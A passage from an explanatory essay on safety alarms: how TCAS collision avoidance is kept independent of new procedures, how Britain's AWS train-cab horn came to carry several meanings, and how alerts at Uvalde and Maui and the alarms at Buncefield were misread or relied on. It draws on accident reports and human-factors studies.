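A made-up example shows why this last condition matters. Suppose a new procedure would have a collision rate of 10⁻⁷ without TCAS, and TCAS would fail to prevent one in ten of those collisions. The rate with TCAS would then be 10⁻⁸, which is below the target. ICAO would still reject the procedure, because the rate without TCAS is almost seven times too high.

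The value of r is also unreliable, because it comes from studies of existing traffic and practices. ICAO says that the benefit of TCAS "would need to be derived anew" for each application. Suppose that half of the collisions expected under the new procedure without TCAS came from a fault that also gave TCAS false information, so that it prevented none of them. With the same equipment, the overall r would rise to 0.55 and the collision rate to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, nearly four times the target.

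According to ICAO, TCAS is independent mainly because it measures range itself and alerts automatically, without waiting for the people responsible for separation to notice a problem. Having its own software adds little by comparison. Independence was never complete, since controllers and TCAS both rely on the altitude that each aircraft reports, but the original safety studies allowed for that. If crews also used TCAS range to keep their distance from other aircraft, a wrong range could bring two aircraft too close together and also prevent TCAS from detecting the danger.

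By these standards, both earlier designs were flawed. MITRE's would have relied on TCAS to halve the spacing, and the in-trail climb used TCAS range to justify a manoeuvre. The circular prohibits basing any manoeuvre on tracks that come only from the collision-avoidance equipment. The in-trail climb was still much safer, because it affected one pair of aircraft for a few minutes under a controller's authority, while MITRE's spacing would have applied to whole tracks.

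ICAO allowed the new system to share a screen with TCAS. The safety studies behind TCAS had not counted any safety benefit from the traffic display, so sharing it wouldn't weaken their conclusions, provided that TCAS alerts had priority and no aircraft appeared twice.

The principle of independence has lasted. EUROCONTROL's *IAPA Project Final Report* (2005), on how the two kinds of equipment would interact, starts from the position that the collision-avoidance system should keep the same role in future operations. Some current versions of the system use broadcast positions to send fewer queries, but according to the FAA they issue resolution advisories only for aircraft they also query themselves.

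### The same climb with broadcast positions

The In-Trail Procedure is the successor to the in-trail climb. It uses ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), in which each aircraft regularly transmits its identity and its position, usually from satellite navigation. A crew can read the other aircraft's flight number on the screen, so nobody has to switch off a transponder. In a European trial, pilots could see traffic up to 200 miles away, according to FlightGlobal. TCAS still measures range independently, so an error in the broadcast position that made a climb look safe would not affect its measurement.

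*Operational Improvements From Using the In-Trail Procedure in the North Atlantic* (Chartrand, Bussink and colleagues, 2009) sets out the conditions for the procedure. A crew may climb or descend by up to 4,000 feet past one or two aircraft going roughly the same way, provided the distance along the track stays at least 10 miles. The equipment checks that the broadcast data are good enough and calculates the distance and the difference in speed. The crew includes these details in its request to the controller and checks them again before starting the manoeuvre.

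According to AINonline's *FAA Extends Pacific In-trail Procedures Evaluation*, the controller verifies that the aircraft are flying in the same direction and that the closing speed is no more than Mach 0.06, or about 35 knots at cruising height. At that speed, the gap shrinks by almost 6 miles in ten minutes. A crew that began such a climb 12 miles behind could end up well inside the 10-mile minimum, so the starting distance has to depend on the difference in speed.

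Researchers assessed the parts of the in-trail procedure separately before airlines used it. *Safety and Performance Analysis of the Non-Radar Oceanic/Remote Airspace In-Trail Procedure* estimated the risk of a collision when everything goes as intended, and left human and communication errors to a separate hazard analysis. *Enhanced Oceanic Operations Human-In-The-Loop In-Trail Procedure Validation Simulation Study* (Palmer, Palmer and colleagues, 2008) reports how twelve airline pilots flew the procedure in a simulator. *In-Trail Procedure Air Traffic Control Procedures Validation Simulation Study* (Chartrand, Hewitt and colleagues) describes how the Australian air traffic service and NASA tested the controllers' part of the procedure in August 2007.

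The FAA then evaluated the procedure on ordinary passenger flights over the Pacific, with twelve United Boeing 747s. Few crews asked to use it. By late 2012, only 81 of the 598 pilots due for training had been trained. *Progression of Human Factors Considerations for the In-Trail Procedure* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2016) reports about five requests a month in 2015, only slightly more than the three or four a month in the original trial. Cardosi and Lennertz, of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, interviewed pilots and controllers to find out why there were so few requests.

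In 2013, when Volpe researchers spoke to 21 pilots and five controllers, pilots were reluctant to request the procedure and wanted hands-on practice first. Controllers confused it with another procedure and disliked having to override their own conflict-detection software to approve it. By January 2016, when Cardosi and Lennertz spoke to 16 pilots and five controllers, both groups were more comfortable with it. Fourteen of the pilots had requested the procedure at least once, and controllers had approved about half of their requests. Controllers had wrongly refused some because the other aircraft didn't belong to United. One captain disliked the procedure because he thought it made him responsible for separation, but changed his mind when he learned that the controller stayed responsible.

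Yet the FAA estimated that the equipment saved 573 pounds (260 kg) of fuel per flight. According to Cardosi and Lennertz, most of this saving came from pilots using the display in other ways, and little from the procedure it was meant to support. Chartrand and colleagues had already found in their North Atlantic simulations that the display could bring benefits even without the new procedure. They noted that most crews never asked for a different level during the crossing, although good levels were often free. A crew that can see the traffic has a better idea of when to ask for an ordinary climb.

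The pilots also used the display to find aircraft ahead that they could ask about winds and turbulence, and to see who would reach the customs queue before them. Several watched for signs of queues at a busy airport and adjusted their speed to avoid a holding pattern. Most of these uses seem harmless because the crew still needs the controller's permission to change course or level. Changing speed is more doubtful. A pilot who slows down 200 miles out gives the controller plenty of time to adapt, but the A340 crew who slowed early on approach upset the spacing behind them.

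The interviews probably make the display look a little more popular than it was, since any available 747 pilot could take part and a few came only because they wanted to keep the display. The interviews still show that even a carefully assessed new use can lead to informal uses that the original assessment didn't cover. ICAO has since added the In-Trail Procedure to its standard air traffic procedures.

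### Is safer than today good enough?

ICAO's draft says that showing a new application is safer than current practice would not usually be enough. A reasonable objection is that this standard can delay safety improvements. Suppose current practice causes 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour and a new procedure would cause 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is twice the target. While the new procedure is being refined, passengers face more than three times the risk they would face under it. Delay can also keep crews in turbulence and strong headwinds, which the US pilots' association wanted them to be able to leave by using an in-trail descent.

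Flying cannot prove that the target has been met, either. If no collisions occurred, it would take about 200 million flight hours to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Twelve airliners flying 5,000 hours a year each would need more than 3,000 years. In practice, the evidence has to come from analysis and simulation, which depend on assumptions that a critic can always question.

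ICAO answers that a really new application has no counterpart in current practice to compare it with in detail. Assessors would also have to justify the 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the example, which takes most of the analysis that the fixed target requires. A comparison with today would save effort only if they could judge which practice was safer without estimating either risk, which is hard when the new one can fail in new ways.

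When ICAO first required airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment, it settled for comparing the risk with and without the equipment. ICAO recognised that the equipment could not prevent every collision and might cause some risk of its own, but expected it to reduce the overall risk significantly. According to the 2003 draft, the decision did not consider the absolute level of safety in either case.

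The two positions are consistent, because TCAS was added to the existing separation between aircraft without reducing it. If such an addition reduces risk overall, there is little reason to delay it until it meets a fixed target. The same argument applies to a display that helps crews ask better-informed questions. It does not apply to MITRE's concept, which would have replaced a wide separation of known value with a warning of uncertain value. For such uses ICAO's stricter test seems right, and the word "usually" leaves some room for exceptions. A limited trial like the FAA's also avoids some of the drawbacks of waiting, since the controller can refuse any request that looks unsafe.

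### Changing the alerts to fit the operation

When two aircraft approach closely spaced parallel runways, TCAS can issue resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb or descend, even if both aircraft are where they should be. If the runways are 1,000 feet apart, two aircraft landing side by side are 0.16 nautical miles from each other. That is inside the 0.20-nautical-mile limit for a resolution advisory between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground.

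ICAO foresaw this in 2003 and accepted that some resolution advisories might have to be disabled if something else gave equivalent protection. An alert from the spacing system might be enough if the system also kept checking the broadcast positions against the range measured by TCAS, and the crew broke off the approach whenever the two disagreed. A collision threat would then arise only if both sources were wrong at once. The alert alone would not be enough, because it would use the same data as the approach.

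TCAS already has a setting that gives traffic advisories only. It stops the unwanted instructions, but it also stops the one a crew would need if an unrelated aircraft came into their path. The FAA now wants crews to use this setting as little as possible in flight.

ACAS Xo is the newer ACAS Xa with optional functions for particular operations. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* describes these functions as modes that prevent unwanted alerts during parallel runway operations or while crews keep their distance from other aircraft by eye. The engineers are trying to adapt the warning system to the new operation so that pilots don't have to ignore it or switch part of it off.

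ICAO reports that simulations like those used for TCAS predicted fewer near-collisions when aircraft use ACAS Xa. But a mode adapted to hold back alerts also needs separate evidence that it will alert in time when one of the two aircraft drifts towards the other.

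## What happens when one alarm is given several meanings?

Engineers designed the cab horn of British railways' Automatic Warning System (AWS) to warn drivers about signals. After fatal accidents in 1969 and 1975, the railway began using the same horn for speed restrictions, and it now covers some level crossings as well. The main study of how these extra uses affected drivers came about thirty years after the first accident. ICAO, by contrast, wants a safety assessment before crews use collision-avoidance equipment in a new way.

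### A horn, a button and a disc

AWS relies on magnets between the rails, usually about 200 yards (180 metres) before the signal they belong to. A receiver under the train detects them. *Overspeed at Sandy South Junction, Bedfordshire* (2019), a report from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what happens in the cab. If the signal is green, a bell sounds, a disc on the desk shows all black, and the driver doesn't need to do anything. If the signal is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the driver has 2.7 seconds to press a button before the brakes come on automatically. The disc then shows a black and yellow pattern, which drivers call the "sunflower". It stays that way until the train passes a magnet that sounds the bell.

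Pressing the button keeps the driver in control of the train, but it doesn't prove that the driver knows what the horn was for. Drivers also have a good reason to press quickly. Stanton and Walker describe an unwanted brake application as highly inconvenient in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*.

AWS was designed to support semaphore signals, which have moving arms, and its two sounds only had to distinguish clear from caution. On many lines, a colour-light signal can be green, double yellow (be ready to stop at the signal after next), single yellow (be ready to stop at the next signal) or red. The horn sounds for all of these except green. It therefore had several meanings even before anyone used it for speed restrictions, but they were closely related, and a driver could tell them apart by looking at the signal just ahead.

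### How speed restrictions came to share the horn

On 7 May 1969 an express from London took a sharp curve at Morpeth in Northumberland at about 80 mph, twice the limit. Six people died. Mike Peart writes in *The redoubtable Captain Tyler*, an article for the Friends of the National Railway Museum, that the signals were clear and the driver may have been preoccupied by a notice about losing four minutes on an earlier train. AWS warned drivers only about signals, so it could not warn him about the curve. The inspecting officer recommended an illuminated warning board at braking distance from the curve, with an AWS-type magnet 200 yards before it.

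The change took years. According to Hansard (1972), the record of Parliament, the minister said it had taken considerable time to agree the details and decide which places needed the new warning. The accident report came out in January 1973. At Morpeth, the railway fitted the board and magnet only for northbound trains, because southbound trains met a series of progressively lower speed limits. In 1984 a southbound sleeper train derailed on the same curve at an estimated 85 to 91 mph, injuring 35 people. A magnet might not have helped, since the driver admitted he had been drinking.

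On 6 June 1975 another sleeper train derailed at Nuneaton, where track work had reduced the speed limit to 20 mph. The encyclopedia article *Nuneaton rail crash* says that the train was going at four times that limit and that six people died. The gas lamps that lit the warning board had failed. The railway has put AWS magnets at temporary speed restrictions ever since.

Adding magnets was a sensible response to these accidents. They worked when a lamp was out, and the brakes would come on if the driver didn't react. They also needed no new equipment in the cab, whereas a new sound for speed would have meant changing every cab. But a speed restriction has no "clear" state, so its magnet sounds the horn for every train, however slowly it is going.

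A driver also can't assume that every speed sign has a magnet. Under a standard that Stanton and Walker quote, a permanent restriction gets one if the speed limit on the approach is at least 60 mph and the drop is at least a third. A reduction from 90 mph to 60 therefore sets off the horn, and a reduction from 90 to 65 does not. About 1,000 sites met this test in 2003. Stanton and Walker list six uses of AWS besides ordinary signals:

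- some permanent speed restrictions;
- all temporary ones;
- some level crossings;
- indicators that tell a driver they have passed a red signal;
- "cancelling boards";
- other places, such as magnets for testing trains at depots.

They trace the problem to accident investigations, which have to make definite recommendations and tend to address the most recent failure. Nobody seems to have been responsible for how many meanings one horn could have.

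### What 277 drivers reported

The Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's standards body, commissioned a study of these extra uses. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS* (McLeod, Walker and Mills, 2005) examined whether the extra uses had made drivers less reliable, in what circumstances, and whether this could be predicted. The researchers held focus groups, rode in cabs, looked at incident records and surveyed 277 drivers.

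More than three-quarters of the drivers had come across an unexpected magnet, and temporary speed restrictions accounted for 18% of these magnets. About 44 drivers (16%) had been confused about what a warning meant, and 34% of the sites where this happened involved an extra use of AWS. When the researchers asked what made AWS riskier, the top three answers were emergency, temporary and permanent speed restrictions, in that order.

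These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all AWS warnings comes from the extra uses, which McLeod and colleagues don't report. If the extra uses produced 10% of all warnings, their 34% share of the confusing sites would be more than three times the expected share. If they produced half of all warnings, they would be less confusing than signals.

The survey also covered automatic cancelling, which means pressing the button without thinking about the warning. Of the 277 drivers, 155 (56%) said they had done this at least once. Most had done it one to six times, and only about 2% did it daily. The extra uses accounted for around 20% of the reasons drivers gave. One driver said the horn for a temporary restriction could seem less important than the signals ahead. Other reasons included personal factors, the number of warnings and long runs of yellow signals.

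Drivers' habit of cancelling the horn automatically is older than its extra uses. A companion paper, *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, quotes a railway writer who warned in 1965, four years before the accident at Morpeth, that frequent cancelling on busy lines could become a reflex. No longer sounding the horn for speed restrictions would therefore not end the habit, though it might make it less common.

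### Pressing before the horn

The researchers also had a small sample of data from on-train recorders, covering 11 horns. For seven of these, the driver was operating the button before the horn began. For the other four, the driver pressed it after an average of 0.60 seconds, and never later than 0.89 seconds. McLeod and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the response thoroughly or were anticipating the horn, probably because they could see the magnet on the track.

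A driver who presses the button early may be inattentive and pressing at the sight of any magnet, or may be well prepared, with a hand on the button, having seen the magnet coming and knowing which signal it belongs to. Both presses look the same in the recorder's data. The early presses do show that pressing the button is poor evidence that the driver has understood the warning.

The driver accelerated after five of the 11 horns and braked after three. Accelerating can be correct, for example when a restriction doesn't require the train to slow down. The original designers could assume that a horn meant "prepare to slow down", but drivers now have to work out each time whether it does.

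The sample is too small to show how common early pressing was. Seven out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 89% even if the occasions had been chosen at random, and they were not, because the data came from one driver on one route on one day. Stanton and Walker, describing what appears to be the same sample, report 21 warnings, perhaps because they counted bells as well as horns.

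### Twenty scenarios and eighteen factors

McLeod and colleagues were most concerned about mode errors, in which someone responds correctly to a situation other than the one they are in. In incident records from 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of passing a red signal was a failure to respond to an earlier caution signal. The driver had correctly cancelled the horn but misunderstood the situation and did not brake.

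The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, based mainly on discussions with drivers, and drew each one along a timeline. They then marked where any of 18 situational factors was likely to be present. In their model, they assumed only that any factor present during a warning raises the risk of a mode error, and that more factors raise it further. They did not account for how two factors might make each other worse.

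Four factors were much more common than the rest. Expectations about the route ahead and uncertainty about what a warning referred to each appeared in 14 of the 20 scenarios. A sunflower that could refer to more than one thing appeared in 13, and so did a warning that needed no action. The number of warnings was a factor in only three scenarios, and monotony in one. This suggests the meaning of the horn is a bigger problem than how often it sounds, although the counts partly reflect which scenarios the researchers chose to write.

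Some of the scenarios show how varied the mistakes can be:

- A driver brakes for a temporary restriction, but not hard enough for a red signal that comes before the restriction begins.
- Two magnets are so close together that their horns merge into one. The driver presses once and may not realise there were two warnings.
- A freight driver gets an early warning of a restriction on a line built for 125 mph trains. The slower train takes so long to reach the restriction that the driver forgets it.
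- A driver braking for a station gets a horn for the level crossing beyond it. After the stop, the driver thinks the sunflower refers to the next signal.

### How a driver blames the wrong thing

In the study's first scenario, a train is accelerating on a line where the limit rises in steps to 90 mph and then drops. There is a magnet for the drop. Trains on this route have only reached about 60 mph by then, so they never have to brake for the lower limit. The signal just before the magnet is usually green, but one day it is at caution because the next signal is red.

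| | An ordinary day | The day of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Green: bell, disc all black | Caution: horn, press, disc black and yellow |
| Speed restriction | Horn, press, disc black and yellow | Horn, press, disc black and yellow |
| What the driver must do next | Nothing | Brake for a red signal |

After the speed restriction, the cab looks the same on both days. The last sound was a horn, and the sunflower shows black and yellow. The driver knows from experience that this horn needs no action and may assume that the sunflower refers to it too. Only the driver's memory of the first signal could correct this assumption, because the second horn left the sunflower looking the same. McLeod and colleagues counted six factors that could be present at this point.

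That memory may fade quickly. Stanton and Walker, drawing on older psychological research, say that people have a 50% chance of losing a single item from working memory after about 70 seconds, but with three items this falls to about seven seconds. A train at 60 mph covers about 190 metres in that time. The real figure may be longer, since a caution signal surely matters more to a driver than most things people memorise in a laboratory, but the sunflower was meant to save drivers from having to rely on memory.

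All the study's remedies for this case remove the second horn. The railway could lower the 90 mph limit to a speed that trains actually reach, so there is no large drop to warn about. It could also use signals to slow trains or enforce the restriction with automatic braking. The researchers were not asked to consider adding new tones or indications to AWS, which would have been a more direct way to separate the meanings.

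### Three incidents on the track

In a very similar incident on 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire, 44 seconds after a passenger train had gone through. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) found that the driver had missed the preceding caution signal and misunderstood the AWS warning. The board and magnet for a temporary 85 mph speed restriction were just before the caution signal. The charter train was already limited to 75 mph, so the restriction required no action from its driver. RAIB gives distraction in the cab as the main reason for the mistake, and the incorrect position of the board as a possible one.

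Using AWS at speed restrictions also helped to disable the protection at signals. Earlier in the journey, AWS had applied the brakes at a speed restriction, and the crew had isolated it to get round the braking. On that locomotive, isolating AWS also disabled the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a separate system that brakes a train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. RAIB found that isolating AWS in this way had almost certainly become accepted among some crews, probably because they couldn't always notice the warnings and wanted to avoid delays.

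In the Sandy incident of October 2018, a signal's bell erased the reminder of a speed restriction. Engineers had found a crack in the track and imposed an emergency limit of 20 mph. The driver of a London-bound train was unwell and reaching for painkillers as he approached at about 125 mph. He cancelled the first horn within about a second and later did not remember it. Three seconds after passing the first magnet, he passed a second, cancelled that horn too and looked up. He saw the warning board for about a second and thought it applied only to trains taking another track.

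Four seconds after the second magnet, the train passed the magnet for a green signal. The bell sounded and the sunflower turned black, even though the speed restriction was still ahead. RAIB says this removed the visual reminder and may have confirmed the driver's belief that the restriction didn't apply to him. The train went over the cracked section at 121 mph, but nobody was hurt.

The driver didn't know about the restriction before he set out, because his company no longer passed on such notices. The rule requiring this was removed in 2008, after a freight operator complained that the notices cost it about £60,000 a year and that the trackside equipment gave enough warning. The extra use of AWS had become a reason to remove another source of the same information, and RAIB found that the committee hadn't properly considered the risk.

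Ladbroke Grove, in west London, was the site of the most serious accident in which the meaning of the horn may have played a part, though its role is harder to establish there than in the other accidents. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal and hit an express, killing 31 people, including both drivers. The commuter train's driver had cancelled the horn for the red signal in 0.65 seconds and then applied full power. Stanton and Walker suggest that he saw a triangular speed sign near the signal and thought the horn was for that.

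This would explain why he accelerated. However, that sign had no magnet, so he would have had to confuse it with the kind that does. The official inquiry put more weight on the signal being hard to see, which bright, low sunlight made worse. The driver had been qualified for just over a month, and no one could ask him what he thought the horn meant.

### Had the extra uses made the railway less safe?

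McLeod and colleagues concluded that people should assume the extra uses of AWS had made drivers less reliable. They gave four reasons. First, one warning can refer to many things, and drivers can tell them apart only through their own awareness and route knowledge. Second, several warnings are often in force at once, so drivers have to remember how many there are and what each is for. Third, the sunflower can't help them remember, because it shows only whether the last sound was a horn or a bell. Fourth, the right response varies far more than it did when AWS was used only for signals.

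These arguments follow from how AWS works, so they don't depend much on the survey. They make a convincing case that the extra uses created new ways for drivers to make a mistake, but they don't show how often drivers make it. The survey relied on drivers' memories, and people are bad at reporting what they do without thinking. The study did not estimate absolute risk. According to the study, its method needed further validation and was better suited to explaining past incidents than predicting new ones.

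The study also didn't compare this risk with the accidents that the extra warnings prevent. Suppose the warnings stop ten dangerous cases of speeding a year but cause three more trains to pass red signals. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of event is likely to be, which nobody has measured. The drivers thought the railway would be less safe if AWS were used only for signals. Their view deserves some weight because they had to deal with the confusion, but they would notice useful warnings more easily than their own mistakes, some of which they could miss entirely.

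There is also evidence that the horn works as an alert: the companion paper cites research on drivers' eye movements, which found that at a significant proportion of signals the driver was looking elsewhere until the AWS sound drew their attention. The horn probably helps drivers notice speed boards in the same way, so removing all the extra uses could lose some useful warnings. Most of the study's recommendations would keep these while removing redundant ones, spacing magnets further apart and making the layout of temporary restrictions more consistent.

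### What has changed since the study

The biggest change is TPWS, which Britain installed widely after Ladbroke Grove. Drivers can't stop it from braking by pressing a button, as they can with AWS. ORR, the rail regulator, says TPWS dramatically reduced the risk from trains passing red signals. If a driver mistakes the reason for a horn and runs past a protected signal, TPWS will usually limit the consequences, provided nobody has isolated it. It did not slow the train at Sandy, where the danger was a temporary speed limit.

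TPWS introduced a new ambiguity. In *Better safety, not more safety*, van der Mark (2016) recalls from his time as a driver that engineers merged it with AWS on many trains. Drivers could no longer cancel a horn in advance, and on fast trains they had only 2 seconds to cancel it. More trains stopped unexpectedly, and drivers couldn't easily see which of the two systems had applied the brakes. Some routinely reset the equipment and drove on without calling the signaller. One did this after passing a red signal where two tracks became one, and an alert signaller prevented a possible head-on collision.

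One of the 20 scenarios describes almost exactly this mistake. A driver passes a red signal, doesn't notice the TPWS light, assumes AWS has applied the brakes for no reason, and sets off again. According to van der Mark, newer cab displays show the two systems separately, but many older trains won't benefit. His article is one driver's account, though the near-collision he describes led to a rule requiring drivers to report every such stop.

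The extra use of AWS is still official practice. RAIB's *Overspeeding incidents at Wood Green, and Melton Lane level crossing*, which covers two events in June 2023, cites rules in force since December 2021 that require a portable AWS magnet at temporary and emergency speed restrictions. After Sandy, RAIB recommended that the industry look for other technology to warn drivers near a restriction. The long-term plan is to replace trackside signals with displays in the cab, which can show drivers the actual speed limit.

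Drivers' expectations remain a problem even when a warning has a clear meaning. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 11. Overspeeding* (2026) describes trains approaching Spital Junction, where a signal warned of a slower, diverging route. The drivers expected to go straight ahead and didn't respond properly. Better displays may stop drivers from confusing two warnings, but may not ensure that they believe the one they see.

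### School alerts in Uvalde

Most people who receive a public alert have much less to help them interpret it than train drivers, who train for months and know their routes. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The Texas House of Representatives committee that investigated the shooting found, in its *Interim Report 2022*, that the school district had sent around 50 alerts since February, or roughly three a week, because of "bailouts", in which people in a car that police are chasing stop and run away.

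The alert system didn't always distinguish a bailout from an attack on the school. The committee concluded that frequent alerts had made staff less vigilant, and that many who received one on the day of the shooting assumed it was another bailout. The bailout alerts weren't false, because a police chase near a school is a good reason to lock the doors. But staff learned from them that an alert was usually about something outside the school that would soon be over. In experiments, people similarly respond less to alarms after false ones.

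We can't tell from this case how many people would have survived if the alert had been used only for attacks. The staff described their assumptions when they already knew what had happened. Some never received the alert or received it late, because the school had poor wireless and mobile coverage and not everyone had a phone to hand. The committee also criticised unlocked doors and the police, who waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. Any of these problems could have mattered more than the alert's multiple meanings.

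### Sirens on Maui

On 8 August 2023 a wildfire destroyed much of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed about 100 people. Officials did not sound the outdoor sirens. Herman Andaya, who ran the county's emergency management agency, said at a news conference the following week that the public had learned to seek higher ground when the sirens sounded. He feared that the sirens would send people uphill, towards the fire.

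Wildfire warnings were officially one of the sirens' intended uses, since Hawaii describes them as an all-hazard system and lists wildfires among their purposes. People who hear a siren are supposed to check radio, television or other sources to find out what is happening. But many of the sirens stand along the coast, and residents mainly associated them with tsunamis. Responding as if to a tsunami would have been wrong in this fire. Finding out what a siren meant would also have been difficult, because power and mobile service failed in much of Lahaina that day.

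Andaya's fear was plausible, but nobody can test it because the sirens never sounded. He gave his explanation while under heavy criticism and resigned the next day. Some residents might have gone uphill, but others might have gone outside, seen the smoke and left earlier.

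## What happens when a backup alarm becomes the normal way of working?

When a jet climbs towards an assigned altitude, the pilots should watch the altimeter and level off in time. They also set the altitude beforehand on an altitude alerter. According to SKYbrary's *Altitude Alerter* (2023), a chime or a light typically comes on when the aircraft has less than 1,000 feet to go, and another warning follows if it later strays from the altitude by 200 or 300 feet. The pilots and the alerter are two layers of protection against flying at the wrong altitude, but if the pilots start waiting for the chime, only the alerter is left.

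Suppose that pilots who check the altimeter fail to level off one time in 100, and the alerter also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen together one time in 10,000. If the pilots stop checking, the aircraft flies through its assigned altitude whenever the alerter fails, which is one time in 100. The alerter is as reliable as before, and the pilots notice no difference the other 99 times, so the new habit seems safe to them.

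### A chime that pilots came to wait for

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, asked under what conditions people come to rely on a warning system as their primary device instead of a backup, and whether this is sound. They left the question open but suspected that moderately reliable automatic equipment might be the most dangerous. People expect unreliable equipment to fail and get good at coping, and they rarely have to step in when equipment is very reliable. They also trust moderately reliable equipment, but it still fails now and then, and by then they may no longer know what to do.

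Altitude alerters had been compulsory on American jets since 1972, and NASA (1978) had already studied their effect on pilots. It searched 6,511 incident reports and found 32 separate incidents in which an aircraft was at the wrong altitude and the alerter was a factor. In 20, the crew missed the signal or, in one case, levelled off too early to get one. In ten, the crew had not set the alerter or had set it wrongly. Only two involved a missing or possibly faulty alerter.

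An air traffic controller was the first to notice the mistake on 18 of the 32 occasions, after the safeguards on board had failed. One of the pilots or another crew member noticed first on 11, and the alerter's warning came first only once. These figures don't measure how often the alerter works, because nobody reports a flight on which the chime reminded the crew to level off.

NASA concluded that the altitude alerter had made pilots less aware of their altitude. Its designers meant it as a backup, but it became more than that, "as do most such aids if they function reliably". The evidence that pilots had become less aware came mainly from pilots who said so in their reports. The researchers didn't measure how often pilots looked at the altimeter before and after they got the alerter.

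One report came from an airline pilot who was flying as a reservist in a military C-130 with no altitude alerter. The aircraft sank 1,000 feet below its assigned altitude before a controller asked about it. It was descending at about 150 feet a minute, so if that rate was steady, nobody noticed for almost seven minutes. NASA uses the case to illustrate how dependent pilots become on backup devices. The pilot's own explanation was that the autopilot had worked perfectly for hours, which tempted him to leave altitude out of his instrument checks. Both explanations may be right, since an airline pilot would be used to having an alerter as a backup to the autopilot.

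The alerter is also less independent than it looks, because it relies on the crew to enter the assigned altitude. If they mishear the controller and set the wrong number, they will fly to the wrong altitude and the alerter will chime as usual. In one of NASA's cases, the controller had cleared a crew to 14,000 feet, but the alerter was still set to 16,000 feet from the previous flight. A US Airways presentation on its altitude training lists a wrongly set alerter among the major reasons for altitude deviations.

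Like the horn in British train cabs, the chime had more than one meaning. On many aircraft it sounded both when the crew was approaching the right altitude and when they were leaving it. One pilot estimated that he heard it 360 times a month, nearly always in normal flight. One crew descended through their altitude, heard the chime and at first took it for the usual sign that they were getting close. In 1977 the US authorities let airlines remove the sound on approach and keep only a light, as long as a sound still warned of a deviation. Pilots on short flights generally wanted this change. Some on long flights preferred to keep the sound, especially at the end of a tiring journey.

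A distraction can defeat both layers at once. Wiener and Curry describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in the Florida Everglades in December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft sank slowly from 2,000 feet into the ground. The alerter's chime is audible on the cockpit voice recording, but nobody reacted. The crew were relying on the autopilot, and there is no sign that they were also counting on the chime. But the problem that kept them from looking at the altimeter probably also kept them from noticing the chime, so the two layers together were much weaker than the example's 1 in 10,000 would suggest.

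### Do controllers wait for the conflict alert?

Controllers could come to depend on short-term conflict alert in the same way. AVweb's *Computer-Generated Safety Alerts*, a column about older American radar equipment, names "excessive reliance" and needless alerts as the two new problems that automatic alerts had brought, but all its examples concern needless alerts. It reports that conflict alert sounded so often near airports that controllers were tempted to ignore it even when the danger was real.

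People can depend on an alarm even if they tend to ignore it when it sounds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). A controller who has seen many needless alerts may be slow to act on the next one and still take a screen without alerts as a sign that no aircraft are in conflict.

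On the equipment AVweb describes, the absence of an alert was weak evidence that aircraft were safely apart. Near airports, the computer usually tracked only aircraft with an individual transponder code, so it gave no alert if a small aircraft using the general code for visual flight came close to an airliner. The system also aimed to give only 30 seconds' warning of a collision near airports, and 80 seconds elsewhere. A controller who waited for the alert would lose the minutes in which a small turn could have solved the problem.

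It is hard to say how often controllers make conflict alert part of their normal way of working. A US National Academies review of air traffic control noted that most of what was known about people and automation came from cockpits, with some from factories and process plants. EUROCONTROL leaves conflict alert out of its capacity calculations, but that can't stop an individual controller from getting used to the alert.

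### A night of filling at Buncefield

The official investigation of the Buncefield explosion describes people working by alarm in much more detail. At 6:50 pm on Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. Three alarms relied on the tank's gauge, each set at a different level. Supervisors could set the "user high" alarm so they would know when to step in. The "high" alarm was below the tank's maximum working level, and the "high-high" alarm was below an independent switch, which should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm.

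At 3:05 am the gauge stuck, with the reading in the control room still below all three alarm levels. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof, forming a vapour cloud that grew to about 360 metres across. By 6:01 more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Someone then pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. It injured over 40 people but killed no one, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

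The reading had been flat for two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the lower of the investigators' two flow rates for the pipeline, about 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank in that time, nearly a quarter of its capacity. Anyone watching the level closely would have had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. But the Competent Authority found that supervisors "relied on the alarms to control the filling process", and no alarm sounded.

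The eight supervisors had come to treat alarms meant for unusual situations as an ordinary part of filling a tank, though each used them differently. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm and, when storage space was short, reach or even pass the "high-high" alarm. The written procedures didn't explain when this was acceptable, if ever, or what extra precautions it required.

Part of this practice was built into the system, since the "user high" alarm was meant to prompt a supervisor to act. But all three alarms relied on the same gauge, so a supervisor who let the level pass the first alarm, expecting two more, had no extra protection if the gauge stuck. Using one alarm this way might have been fairly safe if the alarms above it had been independent.

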